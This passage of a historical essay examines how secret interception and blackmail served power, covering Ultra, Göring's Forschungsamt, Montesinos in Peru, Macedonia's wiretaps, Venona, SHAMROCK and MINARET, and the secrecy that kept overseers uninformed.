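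| D-Day | Control of the sea and air, and an invasion army | Several months of decrypts before the landings | The Allies kept up the deception and changed the Utah plan |
| Washington Conference | British support and a strong bargaining position | Four days to decode the main cable | Hughes refused to raise Japan's ratio |

The Mediterranean provides the clearest evidence that the value of intelligence depended on the forces available to use it, because the intelligence remained good while the forces changed. From the summer of 1941 Bletchley Park read the Italian cipher for supply shipping to North Africa. Before and during the British offensive that November, according to Hinsley, the share of ships sunk rose from 20 to 50 percent. The Germans then sent more aircraft and neutralised Malta, the island from which the British had been attacking the convoys. Bletchley Park was now reading more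 of the shipping messages, but the British could do little with them. After Malta was resupplied in August 1942, the British sank a third of the cargo and 41 percent of the fuel sent to Rommel in the second half of that month.

Delay could also make good decrypts useless. The British knew a month in advance that Rommel would attack at Gazala, in Libya, in May 1942, but they didn't know how. Until halfway through the battle they were reading the German army's messages at least a week late, and they lost. In June the average delay fell to 24 hours, but the commanders needed time to learn to use the faster intelligence, and they lost the port of Tobruk in the meantime. The British stopped Rommel at El Alamein in July, and their commander, General Auchinleck, said that without Ultra Rommel "would certainly have got through to Cairo".

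More intelligence didn't guarantee better decisions. The Allies were reading far more German messages in the last nine months of the war than in 1941, yet they lost at Arnhem, and the German offensive in the Ardennes surprised them. Hinsley thinks they might have avoided both if they had considered Ultra more carefully.

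## Secret access as a tool for taking and keeping power at home

Like a wartime commander, a politician who eavesdrops on domestic rivals needs the means to act on what he hears, such as police, money or control over jobs. Many democracies, including the United States, have intercepted their own citizens' communications. In the Soviet Union, Nazi Germany, Peru and Macedonia, the eavesdropping apparently served a leader or faction trying to gain or keep power. The evidence ranges from one man's recollection in the Soviet case to signed receipts for bribes in the Peruvian case.

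These cases bear on the claims that interception helps people already in office more than outsiders, and that blackmail needs a credible threat as well as a secret.

### Stalin and the telephone

Boris Bazhanov became Stalin's personal secretary in August 1923 and prepared the agendas of the Politburo, the committee that governed the Soviet Union. Three of its members, Grigory Zinoviev, Lev Kamenev and Stalin, settled political questions among themselves before it met. According to Gallerix's summary of *Memoirs of Stalin's Former Secretary*, Bazhanov once walked into Stalin's office unannounced and found him listening in on government members' telephone calls.

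Stalin could have learned a lot this way about which colleagues were allying against him. The story is plausible, since Bazhanov's job would have let him see such a thing, but it is unproven because it depends on his word. He fled the Soviet Union in 1928 and had good reason to make Stalin look sinister. The English edition, *Bazhanov and the damnation of Stalin* (1990), translates a French version of 1979, published more than fifty years after the events.

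Stalin's rise can also be explained without eavesdropping. In *Lenin's Brain*, Gregory attributes it to his position as the party's general secretary, which let him set the Politburo's agendas and control appointments. He put his own people into key posts until he had working majorities in the Politburo and the Central Committee, and then removed his opponents. By about the end of 1930 he mostly got his way. Eavesdropping might have told him whom to promote or remove, but a colleague who overheard the same calls without controlling appointments could have done much less with them. If the eavesdropping happened, no scandal ended it, and Stalin became a dictator.

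### Göring's telephone monopoly

In the summer of 1932, a caller using a false name warned Hermann Göring, a leading Nazi who had just become president of the German parliament, that somebody was listening to his telephone calls. *Görings NSA* (Fuhrer, 2019) identifies the caller as an old comrade who worked in military counter-espionage. At the time, the constitution allowed the state to tap telephones only in narrow circumstances, such as suspected treason. The surveillance did not keep the Nazis out of government.

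Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and put Göring in charge of the police of Prussia, by far the largest German state. Within weeks, three officials from the defence ministry's cipher office brought Göring a plan for a single national intelligence service. They seem to have met him around the time of the Reichstag fire of 27 February, after which an emergency decree suspended basic rights, including the privacy of letters and telephone calls. Göring liked the plan, but Hitler rejected it because, Fuhrer argues, the head of such a service would know a dangerous amount about everyone, including Hitler. He let Göring set up his own office with a monopoly on tapping telephones, but kept the existing intelligence services.

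Göring called the agency the Forschungsamt, or Research Office, of the Air Ministry. The name was a cover. The Air Ministry had no control over the agency, and the Prussian treasury funded it. The Army Security Agency's *European Axis Signal Intelligence in World War II* (1946), an American study based largely on interrogations, puts the Forschungsamt's staff at about 2,000. Only about 180 of them worked on breaking foreign codes.

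According to *Das Forschungsamt*, an American intelligence summary of 1945, the office set up its telephone stations by tapping lines at the main post office exchange and running them to a private building, where operators could cut in on any conversation and record it. The Berlin station had more than a hundred staff, including 50 to 60 listeners, and AI could now do much of their work.

Every tap needed Göring's approval, and anyone ranking below him and Hitler could be tapped. For a time the office listened to the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, including on very intimate matters. Fuhrer thinks the order came at least from Göring and possibly from Hitler.

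In January 1934 the taps apparently helped decide a struggle over the Protestant churches. Ludwig Müller, the Reich Bishop, had issued a decree that made him their dictator, and many pastors objected. The Press Association's *Servant of State* relayed a report from the Daily Telegraph's Berlin correspondent that Göring's men had tapped the opposition pastors' telephones and picked out phrases that sounded disloyal to Hitler. The correspondent called this an important factor in Müller's victory. This account rests on one newspaper report, though it was written at the time. The phrases would have been much less useful in a country where pastors could safely be disloyal to their leader or newspapers could print the pastors' side of the story.

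Nobody can say how much the telephone taps contributed to the purge of June 1934, because the police and SS destroyed their own files on it. Ernst Röhm led the SA, the Nazi Party's paramilitary force. Göring and Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, both saw him as a threat to their power, and according to German History in Documents and Images, Göring ordered the collection of evidence in April. On 30 June the SS began killing Röhm's circle and other opponents of the regime. Browder (1990) concludes in *Foundations of the Nazi Police State* that the army supplied most of the incriminating evidence.

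Browder also thinks the organisers may have largely believed in the coup they said they were preventing. People who collect all their rivals' complaints can easily persuade themselves that there is a plot, and the organisers' agents reported every careless remark by a disappointed SA man. When the army and SS took precautions, the SA reacted, and the agents reported that too.

### Why Himmler came out ahead

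Göring controlled telephone tapping while Himmler gained control of more and more of the police, which makes the two men useful to compare. In April 1933 Himmler took command of Bavaria's political police and its concentration camps, which he staffed with his own SS. Over the following year he took over the political police of one German state after another. In the spring of 1934 Göring made him deputy chief of the Gestapo, Prussia's secret police.

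The purge showed why this mattered. Reinhard Heydrich, Himmler's deputy, sent SS men to carry out the killings. Political policemen went along to make the killings look like legal arrests, but according to Browder the SS didn't trust them to shoot. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *1934* records that by the end of the year Himmler had brought all the country's political police forces together under Heydrich. Himmler became chief of all German police in 1936.

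Göring gradually gave up his police powers during these years but kept the Forschungsamt. At one point he complained that Himmler's men were following him. According to a newspaper report relayed in JTA's *Open Warfare Brews Between Hitler Leaders*, Himmler replied that he was responsible for Göring's safety.

The Forschungsamt had one strength in its independence. Göring had placed it nominally under the Air Ministry, which put it beyond the reach of the police, and it stayed out of Himmler's control for most of the war. Walter Schellenberg, who ran the SS's foreign intelligence, urged Himmler from 1942 to take it over. Himmler always refused, saying that Göring would never agree to something that made the SS so strong. He also preferred that Göring answer to Hitler for the telephone tapping, because if Himmler took it over, Hitler might suddenly suspect him of listening in on Hitler himself.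 Hitler had raised much the same worry in 1933. A subordinate with secret access frightens his leader as well as his rivals, which limits how much access he can safely hold.

The Gestapo took over the telephone tapping around mid-1944. An SS takeover of the rest began in February 1945 but achieved little before Germany collapsed. By then Göring was badly informed even about his own standing. On 23 April he sent Hitler a telegram about taking over the leadership. In *Telegram from Göring to Hitler*, Göring (1945) explains that General Koller had told him, on the word of two other generals, that Hitler had called Göring the better man to negotiate. Hitler treated the telegram as treason and stripped him of his offices.

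Accounts differ on how much the Forschungsamt mattered. The American summary of 1945 reports that every other department felt the office was poaching and that every high-ranking Nazi official distrusted it. The summary suggests that Hitler found the office useful for keeping his followers in line, but that it never became as important as it might have. Fuhrer thinks historians have underestimated the office, and that its main work in the early years was helping the Nazis consolidate power. Browder describes its main functions as foreign and military.

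The staff had orders to burn the files in 1945, and very few originals survive. Historians rely heavily on interrogations of Göring and his former employees, who tended to present the office as an objective information service. Their testimony is good evidence of how the office worked but much weaker evidence of whom it harmed. Other evidence shows that Göring lost control of the police to Himmler, which suggests that listening to rivals' telephone calls gave him much less power over them than the ability to arrest them would have.

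### Peru's recorded bribes

The evidence from Peru is much better because Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the country's intelligence service, made people sign receipts for their bribes. President Alberto Fujimori appointed him after winning the 1990 election as a political novice. In 1992 Fujimori closed Congress and suspended the constitution, but he allowed elections again in 1995. From 1998 to 2000 Montesinos worked mainly to get him a third term. McMillan and Zoido (2004), in *How to Subvert Democracy*, reconstruct the cost of that campaign from receipts, written contracts and videotapes Montesinos secretly made of himself handing over money.

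Congress didn't supervise the intelligence service's budget, which was secret and grew at least fifty-fold in the 1990s. By 2000 Montesinos could spend about $1.1 million of it a month without explaining how. Other government agencies gave him another $750,000 a month in unrecorded cash, and he took more from state contracts and illegal businesses. His bookkeeper later put the total at $8 million to $9 million a month.

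He used this money to buy judges, legislators and the owners of television channels, at very different prices.

| Recipients | Typical bribe per month | Estimated total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000 |
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Main television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | Over $3 million |

The total for judges is partly a guess, because McMillan and Zoido lack payment data for many of them. Even so, roughly 85 percent of the money in the table went to television. In return for its $500,000 a month, Channel 2 agreed to let Montesinos review each day's news before broadcast and to show nothing political without his written approval.

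McMillan and Zoido give two main reasons for the difference in price. The first is bargaining power. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, ten short of a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to change parties and five more to stay in their parties and inform on their colleagues. With two votes to spare, he could do without any one of them, so none could demand much. But a single popular television channel could expose him even if he had bought all the others, so each owner could hold out for a high price.

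The second reason is that television reached most Peruvians at once. Someone who learns of a government crime may stay at home because they don't expect others to protest. Viewers of a national broadcast learn about the crime and also know that most other people have heard about it, which makes protest much safer. Judges and legislators constrain a government partly because the government fears this kind of exposure.

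McMillan and Zoido conclude that television was the strongest check on the government. This is probably right, but the size of the bribes alone doesn't prove it. Television owners were richer than judges, so a few thousand dollars would hardly have interested them. Judges also accepted smaller bribes partly because Fujimori had already weakened them. By 1997, 73 percent of the judiciary held provisional posts, from which the government could dismiss them, so it didn't need to offer them large bribes even if their courts were important.

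Montesinos also tapped the telephones of enemies and allies. In his office, a wall of 25 screens showed live pictures from hidden cameras in places such as the presidential palace, Congress and the courts. He said he was addicted to information. This information presumably helped him find people he could bribe and check that they kept their promises, but no direct record shows how much the taps helped. He didn't need surveillance to check on the television channels, because he could watch their broadcasts.

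### What blackmail needs besides a secret

Montesinos blackmailed people too. His agents hid cameras in a brothel, and he used the tapes to persuade people. The tapes of bribes gave him a hold over the people who took the money, and even over the president. Yet he kept haggling with the television owners and paying them every month, even though he already had some of them on video. These payments came to millions of dollars, which suggests that recordings alone were not enough to control people.

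The tapes also showed Montesinos, so he could not use them to ruin a television owner for taking a bribe without revealing that he had paid it. But he had other ways to hurt people. In 1997 Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2, broadcast reports on torture in the intelligence service and on Montesinos's income. Ivcher later told a reporter that he had turned down a $19 million bribe shortly before. The interior ministry stripped Ivcher of his citizenship, so he could no longer legally own a television channel, and a compliant judge gave control of Channel 2 to shareholders loyal to Montesinos.

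Montesinos needed no secret about Ivcher to do this, because he controlled a ministry and a judge. But in response, people demonstrated in Lima, Peru's bishops protested, and the US House of Representatives condemned the government. The other owners could see that Montesinos was able to destroy them but would rather not have to.

A threat also has to leave the victim a reason to give in. Suppose exposure would cost someone L and giving in would cost C. Let r be the chance of exposure if they refuse, and g the chance if they give in. They should give in only if:

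C < (r − g)L

If L is 100, r is 0.8 and g is 0.1, it is worth paying up to 70 to keep the blackmailer quiet. If the secret will probably come out anyway, so that g is 0.7, it is worth paying only 10, because the blackmailer's silence offers little protection even if he is just as willing to carry out the threat.

Something like this may have happened to Montesinos in September 2000. Somebody had taken one of the tapes from his office. It showed him paying an opposition congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to join Fujimori's side. Another congressman, Fernando Olivera, played it at a press conference on 14 September, and Channel N, a small cable channel that Montesinos had never bought, showed it repeatedly. Montesinos warned the other television owners, "If I am screwed, then so are all of you," but they broadcast the tape anyway.

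McMillan and Zoido suggest that too many people had seen or heard about the tape for the owners to ignore it. The owners may also have realised that loyalty would no longer keep their own tapes hidden. When Fujimori threatened to fire him, Montesinos replied that he could "set the prairie on fire", but the threat didn't save him either. Both men fled the country. Fujimori resigned by fax from Japan, and Montesinos was back in Peru the next year to face trial. More than 1,400 people faced criminal charges over their part in the network.

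The evidence from Germany also suggests that secrets aren't enough. Göring's office knew intimate things about Goebbels, but only Hitler could dismiss a minister, so Göring could threaten Goebbels only with what Hitler might do. Goebbels stayed in office until the end of the war. The claim is still hard to test because people who give in to blackmail rarely report it, so failures such as Montesinos's are easier to find than successes.

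### Macedonia's recordings

On 9 February 2015 the main opposition party in Macedonia (now North Macedonia), the SDSM, began publishing recordings of telephone calls. It said the country's own intelligence service had recorded the calls. The people recorded included the prime minister, ministers, judges, the state prosecutor, opposition leaders, journalists and media owners.

The European Commission recruited independent experts to investigate what had gone wrong. The Senior Experts' Group (2015) visited the country three times that spring and reported in June. It found that the domestic security service, the UBK, could listen to calls without asking anyone. Each of the three national telephone companies had to supply equipment that mirrored its entire operational centre for the UBK. The law required a court order to intercept a call, but the equipment worked without one. Records of who had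 called whom were better protected, because the companies held them and released them only on a court order.

The UBK also carried out all surveillance for the police and customs, so it could interfere in criminal investigations. Some of its senior officials were relatives of leading politicians. The UBK appeared to the experts to have worked outside its legal mandate on the government's behalf, "to control top officials in the public administration, prosecutors, judges and political opponents".

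Parliament had two committees to prevent this. One had never met, and the other had met eight times since 2006 but had not inspected the UBK. The second committee's five members needed security clearances from the UBK to see the interception records, and at any time one or two of them didn't have one. The three opposition members had also stayed away for over a year because their party was boycotting parliament.

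The recordings apparently revealed electoral fraud, corruption and political interference in the appointment of judges. They also indicated that officials had threatened to fire public employees who didn't vote for a particular party. Officials didn't need to intercept anyone's calls to make that threat work. In their account of the interceptions, the experts list blackmail among the apparent offences but describe no case in which anyone used a recording to threaten the person recorded. The recordings are therefore much better evidence of what the government was doing than of how it used the UBK's surveillance.

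The service's former director acknowledged to the experts that the recordings came from inside its facilities. The number of people recorded is less certain. The SDSM claimed to have more than 20,000 conversations, while Hetq reported that up to 20,000 citizens had allegedly been wiretapped. These claims are very different, because one tapped telephone can produce hundreds of conversations.

It is also unclear who ordered the recordings, or why a service working for the government recorded its ministers. The experts had no mandate to examine political responsibility. A court convicted a former UBK employee of espionage and illegal interception after a plea bargain, but the experts worried that his sentence might have been a reward for protecting others. By then, prosecutors had only brought cases over the making and leaking of the recordings, not over the crimes that people apparently discussed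 in them. The authorities said the leaking was easier to prove.

*Europe's Macedonian Intervention, Part 4*, an unsigned Balkanalysis investigation, alleges that the experts' report has massive flaws and that the EU was complicit in a scheme. But the report's main technical finding, that the UBK had direct access to the telephone network, concerns equipment that the law required the companies to provide.

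The head of the UBK and two senior ministers resigned during the scandal. According to Freedom House's *Nations in Transit 2016* (2016), the opposition had released 38 batches of recordings by June, and the country was in its worst political crisis since 2001. The parties reached an agreement that month with the EU's help.

### Incumbents and outsiders

One obvious advantage people in office have in intercepting communications is that they can get access through the telephone company. Göring's staff worked from the post office's exchange, and Macedonian law required telephone companies to connect the UBK. An outsider who wants the same access has to break in or recruit someone inside. AI that finds flaws in software could make breaking in much easier, but that would remove only this first advantage.

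The second advantage is that officials can act on what they hear without explaining why. A president who learns that a judge is about to rule against him may be able to promote a different judge or move the case. A minister who learns that an official is talking to the opposition can find an ordinary reason to replace him. An opposition party that learned the same things could do little except publish them, which would usually end its access.

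Secret recordings can still be very powerful once published. In both Peru and Macedonia, their best-documented political effects came after outsiders obtained them. In Peru, one tape helped bring down Fujimori three and a half months after he won an election widely regarded as rigged. In Macedonia, the opposition spread its releases over several months, so ministers had to answer each batch without knowing what would be in the next. The opposition already had the recordings, so it didn't matter if publication ended the UBK's listening.

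Interception seems to help incumbents more while it stays secret, but the recordings can help outsiders more once they leak. Those outsiders had no listening system of their own and depended on governments that had recorded thousands of incriminating conversations and then failed to guard them. A ruler who listened without keeping recordings would run less of this risk, but would also have less material for blackmail.

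The record is probably biased towards incumbents, however, because government interception leaves behind offices, budgets and former employees. An outsider who tapped a few telephones on the way to power could have destroyed the evidence after taking over the police. We also can't use these cases to separate how useful interception is to incumbents from how easily they can get it.

Taking office can also change how a party sees interception. The blogger novica, in *"Priebe" recommendations on communications interception not included in the government program*, noted that the government programme later put forward by the SDSM's leader, Zoran Zaev, left out the interception reforms the experts had recommended. This doesn't show that Zaev meant to use the system himself. But when the Senior Experts' Group (2017) reported again that September, it still called for its recommendations to be implemented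 without delay.

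## Who inside the holder's own state knew

The Macedonian legislators who were supposed to inspect the UBK needed clearances from the UBK to see its records. Rules like this can start without any intent to avoid oversight. Officials usually hide a codebreaking success from ministers, judges and legislators because anyone who knows about it might let the enemy find out. American officials gave this reason many times between 1944 and 1975. It was a good reason to protect a wartime break into Japanese codes, but a much weaker one for hiding that they were reading Americans' telegrams.

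### Marshall's letters to Dewey

By September 1944 Thomas Dewey, the Republican candidate for president, had learned that the United States had been reading Japanese messages before the attack on Pearl Harbor. He could have used this in a damaging speech, since it implied that President Roosevelt's government had been surprised despite reading those messages. But Japan was still using some of the same codes, so General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, decided to ask Dewey to keep quiet.

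Marshall wrote to Dewey because the press would have noticed a meeting. Colonel Carter Clarke, in civilian clothes, took the letter to him in Tulsa, Oklahoma. In the copy the NSA released, Marshall asks Dewey either to promise to keep its contents secret or to return it without reading further. Dewey stopped reading when he saw the word "cryptograph". According to HistoryNet, he told Clarke that he already knew about the codes, so he wouldn't promise to keep silent about them. He was sure Roosevelt was behind the letter and said Roosevelt should be impeached.

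Marshall tried again two days later on easier terms, asking Dewey to keep quiet only about things he didn't already know and didn't later learn from someone else. In this second letter, which the NSA has also released, Marshall gave his word that neither Roosevelt nor the Secretary of War knew he was writing. He told Dewey that the Americans had used decrypts to put their ships in the right place at Midway and were using them to decide where submarines should wait for Japanese convoys. Their main source on Hitler's intentions, he wrote, was the Japanese ambassador in Berlin, who still reported to Tokyo in one of the codes from 1941. Marshall also gave an example of how easily such a source could be lost. American agents had secretly searched Japanese embassy offices in Lisbon without telling the military. Japan responded by changing its military attachés' code worldwide, and more than a year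 later the Americans still couldn't read the new one.

Dewey read this letter in Albany, after insisting that an adviser see it too and that he could keep a copy locked up. He never used it in the campaign. Robarge (2023), in *The Soldier-Statesman in the Secret World*, points out that Dewey had little choice once he had the letter, because the White House could have accused him of helping the Japanese if he spoke. Nobody knows how much his silence hurt his campaign. Roosevelt won by more than seven percentage points, so the speech might not have changed the result.

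Marshall had a possible personal interest in this request. An Army board was investigating Pearl Harbor at the time, and in November it sharply criticised him for not promptly sending important information to the commander in Hawaii. Roosevelt had the board's report sealed until after the war. Marshall had also assured Dewey that the intercepts contained nothing about Japanese intentions towards Hawaii until a message that reached him too late. Yet Robarge describes an intercept from October 1941 that showed Japanese intelligence officers mapping the positions of warships in Pearl Harbor. An officer sent it to Marshall, who later said he did not recall seeing it. Marshall's fear for the codes was well founded, and he may not have been thinking of himself at all, but Dewey had no way to check what Marshall told him.

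Roosevelt also learned before the election that the Army had asked his opponent, Thomas Dewey, to drop an argument against him. Washington Examiner's *Memo reveals how much FDR 'hated' foe Thomas Dewey* quotes a memo by Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest aide, in which Marshall tells Hopkins in late October that someone in the armed services had leaked the secret to Dewey. Hopkins told the president.

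### What Truman knew about Venona

Vice President Harry Truman knew about neither Magic nor Ultra when Roosevelt's death made him president in April 1945. Five days later, Marshall explained Ultra to him in an eyes-only memorandum, describing it as a British source that involved some 30,000 people.

Truman may never have received a proper explanation of Venona, the American project to read Soviet intelligence cables. The Army began the project in 1943. Soviet clerks had enciphered the cables with one-time pads, but under the pressure of war Moscow used some pads twice.

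This gave the Army the same kind of opening the B-Dienst had found in Naval Cypher No. 3, because a codebreaker can cancel out a reused key. Suppose a clerk turns each message into digits and adds a digit of key to each one, dropping any tens. If two messages have a 4 and a 9 in the same position and the key digit is 7, the cables show a 1 and a 6. These differ by 5, as do 4 and 9. A codebreaker who subtracts one cable from the other therefore removes the key and can start guessing at the two messages from the differences.

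The Army made its first breakthrough by 1946. The cover names in the cables referred to Soviet sources inside the American government. One decrypt led the FBI to identify Harry Dexter White, a former senior Treasury official, as one of them. Truman had nominated White to a post at the International Monetary Fund in 1946. When two former communists publicly accused White in 1948, Truman called the charges a "red herring".

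Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued in his book *Secrecy* (1998) that nobody ever told Truman about the Venona decrypts. *Did Truman Know about Venona?* (CIA Center for the Study of Intelligence, 2000) examines his main evidence, an FBI memorandum of October 1949. Admiral Earl Stone, who ran the military's codebreaking agency, wanted to share Venona with the president. General Carter Clarke, who had carried Marshall's letters to Dewey, vehemently disagreed. General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, sided with Clarke and said he would personally take responsibility for advising the president if the material warranted it.

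The memorandum is good evidence that Bradley kept the decision for himself, but it doesn't show what he decided later. According to the Washington Examiner's *The Origins of McCarthyism*, Jerrold and Leona Schecter argue in *Sacred Secrets* (2002) that Moynihan misread the memorandum. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists found more direct counter-evidence in the FBI's files. In October 1950 an official reported to J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, that a decrypt had identified White. Hoover wrote on the report that it would be "swell" to send the substance to Admiral Sidney Souers, Truman's intelligence adviser, for the president's information. The FBI did so the next day, in what it later called "a carefully paraphrased form".

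So some information from Venona reached the White House. Michael Warner, the CIA historian who wrote the 2000 article, found no sign in Truman's library that it reached the president, and thinks it probably didn't. Souers next met Truman privately on 4 November, when Chinese soldiers were appearing in Korea, an election was three days away, and gunmen had just attacked the house where Truman was living. Warner's conclusion is reasonable, but it's partly a guess about what a busy adviser would leave out.

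Even if Souers passed the message on, Truman might not have realised it came from a decrypt. Hoover had been sending him allegations about White since 1945, and Truman had ignored them. A paraphrase that hid the source would have looked like another allegation. British officials who threw away the "Boniface" reports had made a similar mistake about Ultra. Moscow had learned of Venona early on from a spy inside the Army's codebreaking agency, so for a time the Soviets may have known more about it than the president did.

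### SHAMROCK

During the war, military censors could see every international telegram that passed through the United States. In August 1945 the Army wanted to keep seeing foreign governments' telegrams, and sent two men to New York to ask the telegraph companies. Frank Church's Senate committee, which investigated American intelligence in 1975 and 1976, described what happened in *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*. ITT refused outright, while Western Union agreed unless the attorney general ruled the plan illegal. The Army's men went back to ITT and suggested that it wouldn't want to be the only company to refuse. ITT then agreed, provided the attorney general didn't find the plan illegal, and RCA agreed subject to hearing from him too.

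The telegraph companies' lawyers had advised them not to hand over messages, because a 1934 law barred them from disclosing these. The programme, codenamed SHAMROCK, began within weeks anyway, and the committee never found a ruling by the attorney general. In December 1947 Defense Secretary James Forrestal, saying he spoke for President Truman, assured ITT and RCA that they would not be prosecuted, but warned that he couldn't bind his successors. The next year his office tried to get Congress to change the law. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the amendment, but not unanimously, and his office let it drop rather than have senators debate it in public. Forrestal's successor gave the companies another assurance in 1949. As far as anyone could remember, the companies never asked for one again.

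SHAMROCK ran for another 26 years. Louis Tordella, the NSA's deputy director from 1958 to 1974, believed that no president after Truman knew about it. Tordella told Snider in an interview that he sometimes went years without hearing anything about the programme (Snider, 1999, *Recollections from the Church Committee's Investigation of NSA*). Many NSA employees knew it existed, but only the director, the deputy director and one manager were responsible for it, and the manager didn't know what the agency did with the telegrams. Company staff in Washington thought they were giving the telegrams to the FBI.

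By then the programme had changed from the one Forrestal had defended. In the early years the Army and later the NSA sorted paper tape and microfilm by hand, and probably had far too much of it to select messages by their content. RCA began storing its traffic on magnetic tape in 1963. By 1964 the NSA could search these tapes electronically, including for the names of particular Americans. The committee mentions no new approval for this in its account. The companies still assumed, without ever asking, that the NSA wanted only foreign messages.

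The NSA estimated that its analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month in the last two or three years of SHAMROCK. There is no total for the whole thirty years. The committee thought SHAMROCK was probably the largest government interception programme that had ever affected Americans.

### MINARET

The names came from watch lists that other agencies gave the NSA. In the early 1960s the few Americans on these lists mostly had dealings with Cuba or seemed to threaten the president. Then in October 1967 the Army's intelligence chief, General William Yarborough, asked the NSA whether foreign governments were influencing American peace and Black Power groups. Agencies began submitting the names of protesters, and in 1969 the NSA gave the effort a charter and the codename MINARET.

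About 1,200 American names appeared on these lists between 1967 and 1973. The FBI supplied about 950 of them and the Secret Service about 180. The lists affected many more people, because listing an organisation could bring in all its members' messages, and listing a person could bring in any message that mentioned them. The NSA sent out about 2,000 reports based on American names between 1969 and 1973. It destroyed the reports from before 1969. A separate list of 450 Americans suspected of drug trafficking produced about 1,900 more reports.

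The reports showed no significant foreign support for the protesters or control over them. An FBI official testified that the Bureau had got very little of value from submitting names, but General Lew Allen, who became the NSA's director in 1973, told the committee that a major terrorist act had been prevented.

It is hard to say who authorised putting Americans on the watch lists. The board of intelligence agencies that normally set the NSA's tasks never discussed it, though NSA officials argued that the board's members had approved the practice by sending names. In January 1971 Admiral Noel Gayler, then the NSA's director, sent Attorney General John Mitchell and Defense Secretary Melvin Laird a memorandum on the agency's contribution to domestic intelligence. It didn't specifically mention watch lists, and by 1975 neither Mitchell nor Laird recalled them. Gayler himself wasn't sure he had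 known about the American names "in that specific way", although a subordinate testified that Gayler had reviewed every MINARET report.

The Church Committee concluded that at least two attorneys general and two defence secretaries were generally aware that the NSA was monitoring Americans, and that none of them stopped it. A vague briefing let the NSA say it had informed its superiors, who could later say they hadn't understood.

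The NSA handled MINARET reports more secretively than some of its most sensitive foreign intelligence. It left its name off them, gave them no serial numbers, kept them out of the normal files and asked some recipients to destroy or return them within two weeks. NSA officials said this was mainly to protect their sources. But the messages came from the same channels as the agency's ordinary foreign intelligence, and most were personal and innocuous. The committee concluded that the real reason was that the messages involved American citizens. Allen thought the restrictions also made the intelligence much less useful.

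The courts nearly found out about the NSA's watch lists in 1973. A year earlier, the Supreme Court had ruled in the *Keith* case that the government needed a warrant to wiretap domestic groups, even to protect national security. The NSA had intercepted messages of some defendants in another criminal case, and the government dropped the prosecution rather than reveal how, so no judge ever ruled on the watch lists.

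The case did alert Henry Petersen, an assistant attorney general. He wrote that his department had not previously known about the lists, although the NSA said it had shown Gayler's memorandum to two attorneys general. That October his superior, Elliot Richardson, told the NSA that the lists were of questionable legality, and the agency stopped using American names that autumn. Congress had not banned the lists, so a president could have ordered the NSA to start again.

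### How Congress found out

Snider was one of two Church Committee staff members assigned to the NSA in 1975. He learned that the Senate's armed services and appropriations committees, which approved the agency's funding, each had one staff member cleared to know about it. Those staff members had information on its budget but had never examined its conduct. Retired employees complained to him about unfair parking spaces. The agency's work was so compartmented that someone could spend a career there without hearing of SHAMROCK.

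The breakthrough came from the CIA, which had asked its own employees to report past abuses. Their answers mentioned an office in New York where the NSA copied telegrams, and a request to monitor antiwar activists. The NSA delayed for months, then briefed Snider after a press leak made silence pointless. Snider then went to see Tordella.

President Ford telephoned committee members to ask them not to publish their report on SHAMROCK, and his attorney general argued that naming the companies would damage national security. The committee voted to publish anyway, and Church read the report into the record in November 1975. The following March, only a few months before the committee disbanded, the Defense Department told Snider that an NSA employee had come across a file on the programme's origins. The file contained the Army's account of the 1945 meetings.

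In its final report, the committee called the NSA's technology a national asset but warned that it "could be turned against the American people, at great cost to liberty". It noted that the agency's signals intelligence rested on executive directives, with no statute defining or limiting it, and recommended that Congress write one.

Congress responded in part with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. *The Church Committee Hearings & the FISA Court*, by Epsley-Jones and Frenzel, traces the secret court created by the act to these hearings. To target an American inside the country for foreign intelligence, the government generally needed an order from this court and had to show probable cause that the target was an agent of a foreign power. Constitutionally protected speech or protest was not enough on its own. The government probably could not have met this standard for most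 of the names on the MINARET lists, and it would also have needed an order to collect telegrams at the companies' American offices.

The law left most interception abroad outside the control of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which could act only if the government applied to it. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept some Americans' international communications without the court's orders. The public didn't learn of this until December 2005.

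### Swiss ministers and Crypto AG

GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary delegation that investigated Crypto AG, found a similar gap between an intelligence service and the ministers responsible for it. It concluded that Swiss foreign intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign services owned the firm and that it was exporting machines with weak encryption. The service's directors didn't tell the government until 2019. Kaspar Villiger, the defence minister in the early 1990s, may have been an exception. The CIA's history of the operation implies that he knew about it, but he has denied this.

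GPDel accepted that the service could legally use what it had learned, but thought it was wrong to keep something so politically important from ministers for so long. The operation gave the service useful intelligence but put Switzerland's reputation for neutrality at risk. Ministers should have decided whether the intelligence was worth that risk, but they couldn't do so without knowing about the operation.

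### What it costs to tell overseers

The case for tight secrecy is strongest in wartime. On 7 June 1942, just after the Battle of Midway, the Chicago Tribune reported on its front page that the Navy had known of the Japanese plan. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, had to call a press conference that day to suggest that anyone looking at a map could have guessed it. Robarge recounts that a year later a general talked openly about the Yamamoto ambush at a lunch in Washington.

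Each of these leaks, and Dewey's information, apparently came from someone in the armed forces rather than an overseer. This is only weak evidence that overseers are more discreet, because they rarely knew anything to leak. When the Church Committee's staff did learn a secret, part of it appeared in the New York Times within months, and Snider thinks the leak probably came from the committee.

Overseers add more to the risk of a leak when fewer people already know the secret. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of 1,000 insiders has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them leaks it is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. Adding ten overseers who are each ten times as likely to leak raises this only to 67 percent. But if just 20 insiders know, the same ten overseers raise the risk from 2 percent to 11 percent.

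Keeping Ultra from a vice president made little sense when 30,000 people were already involved in it. The argument for excluding overseers is much stronger when the group is tiny, but then nobody else is in a position to object. A few people who used AI to gain secret access could make that argument sincerely.

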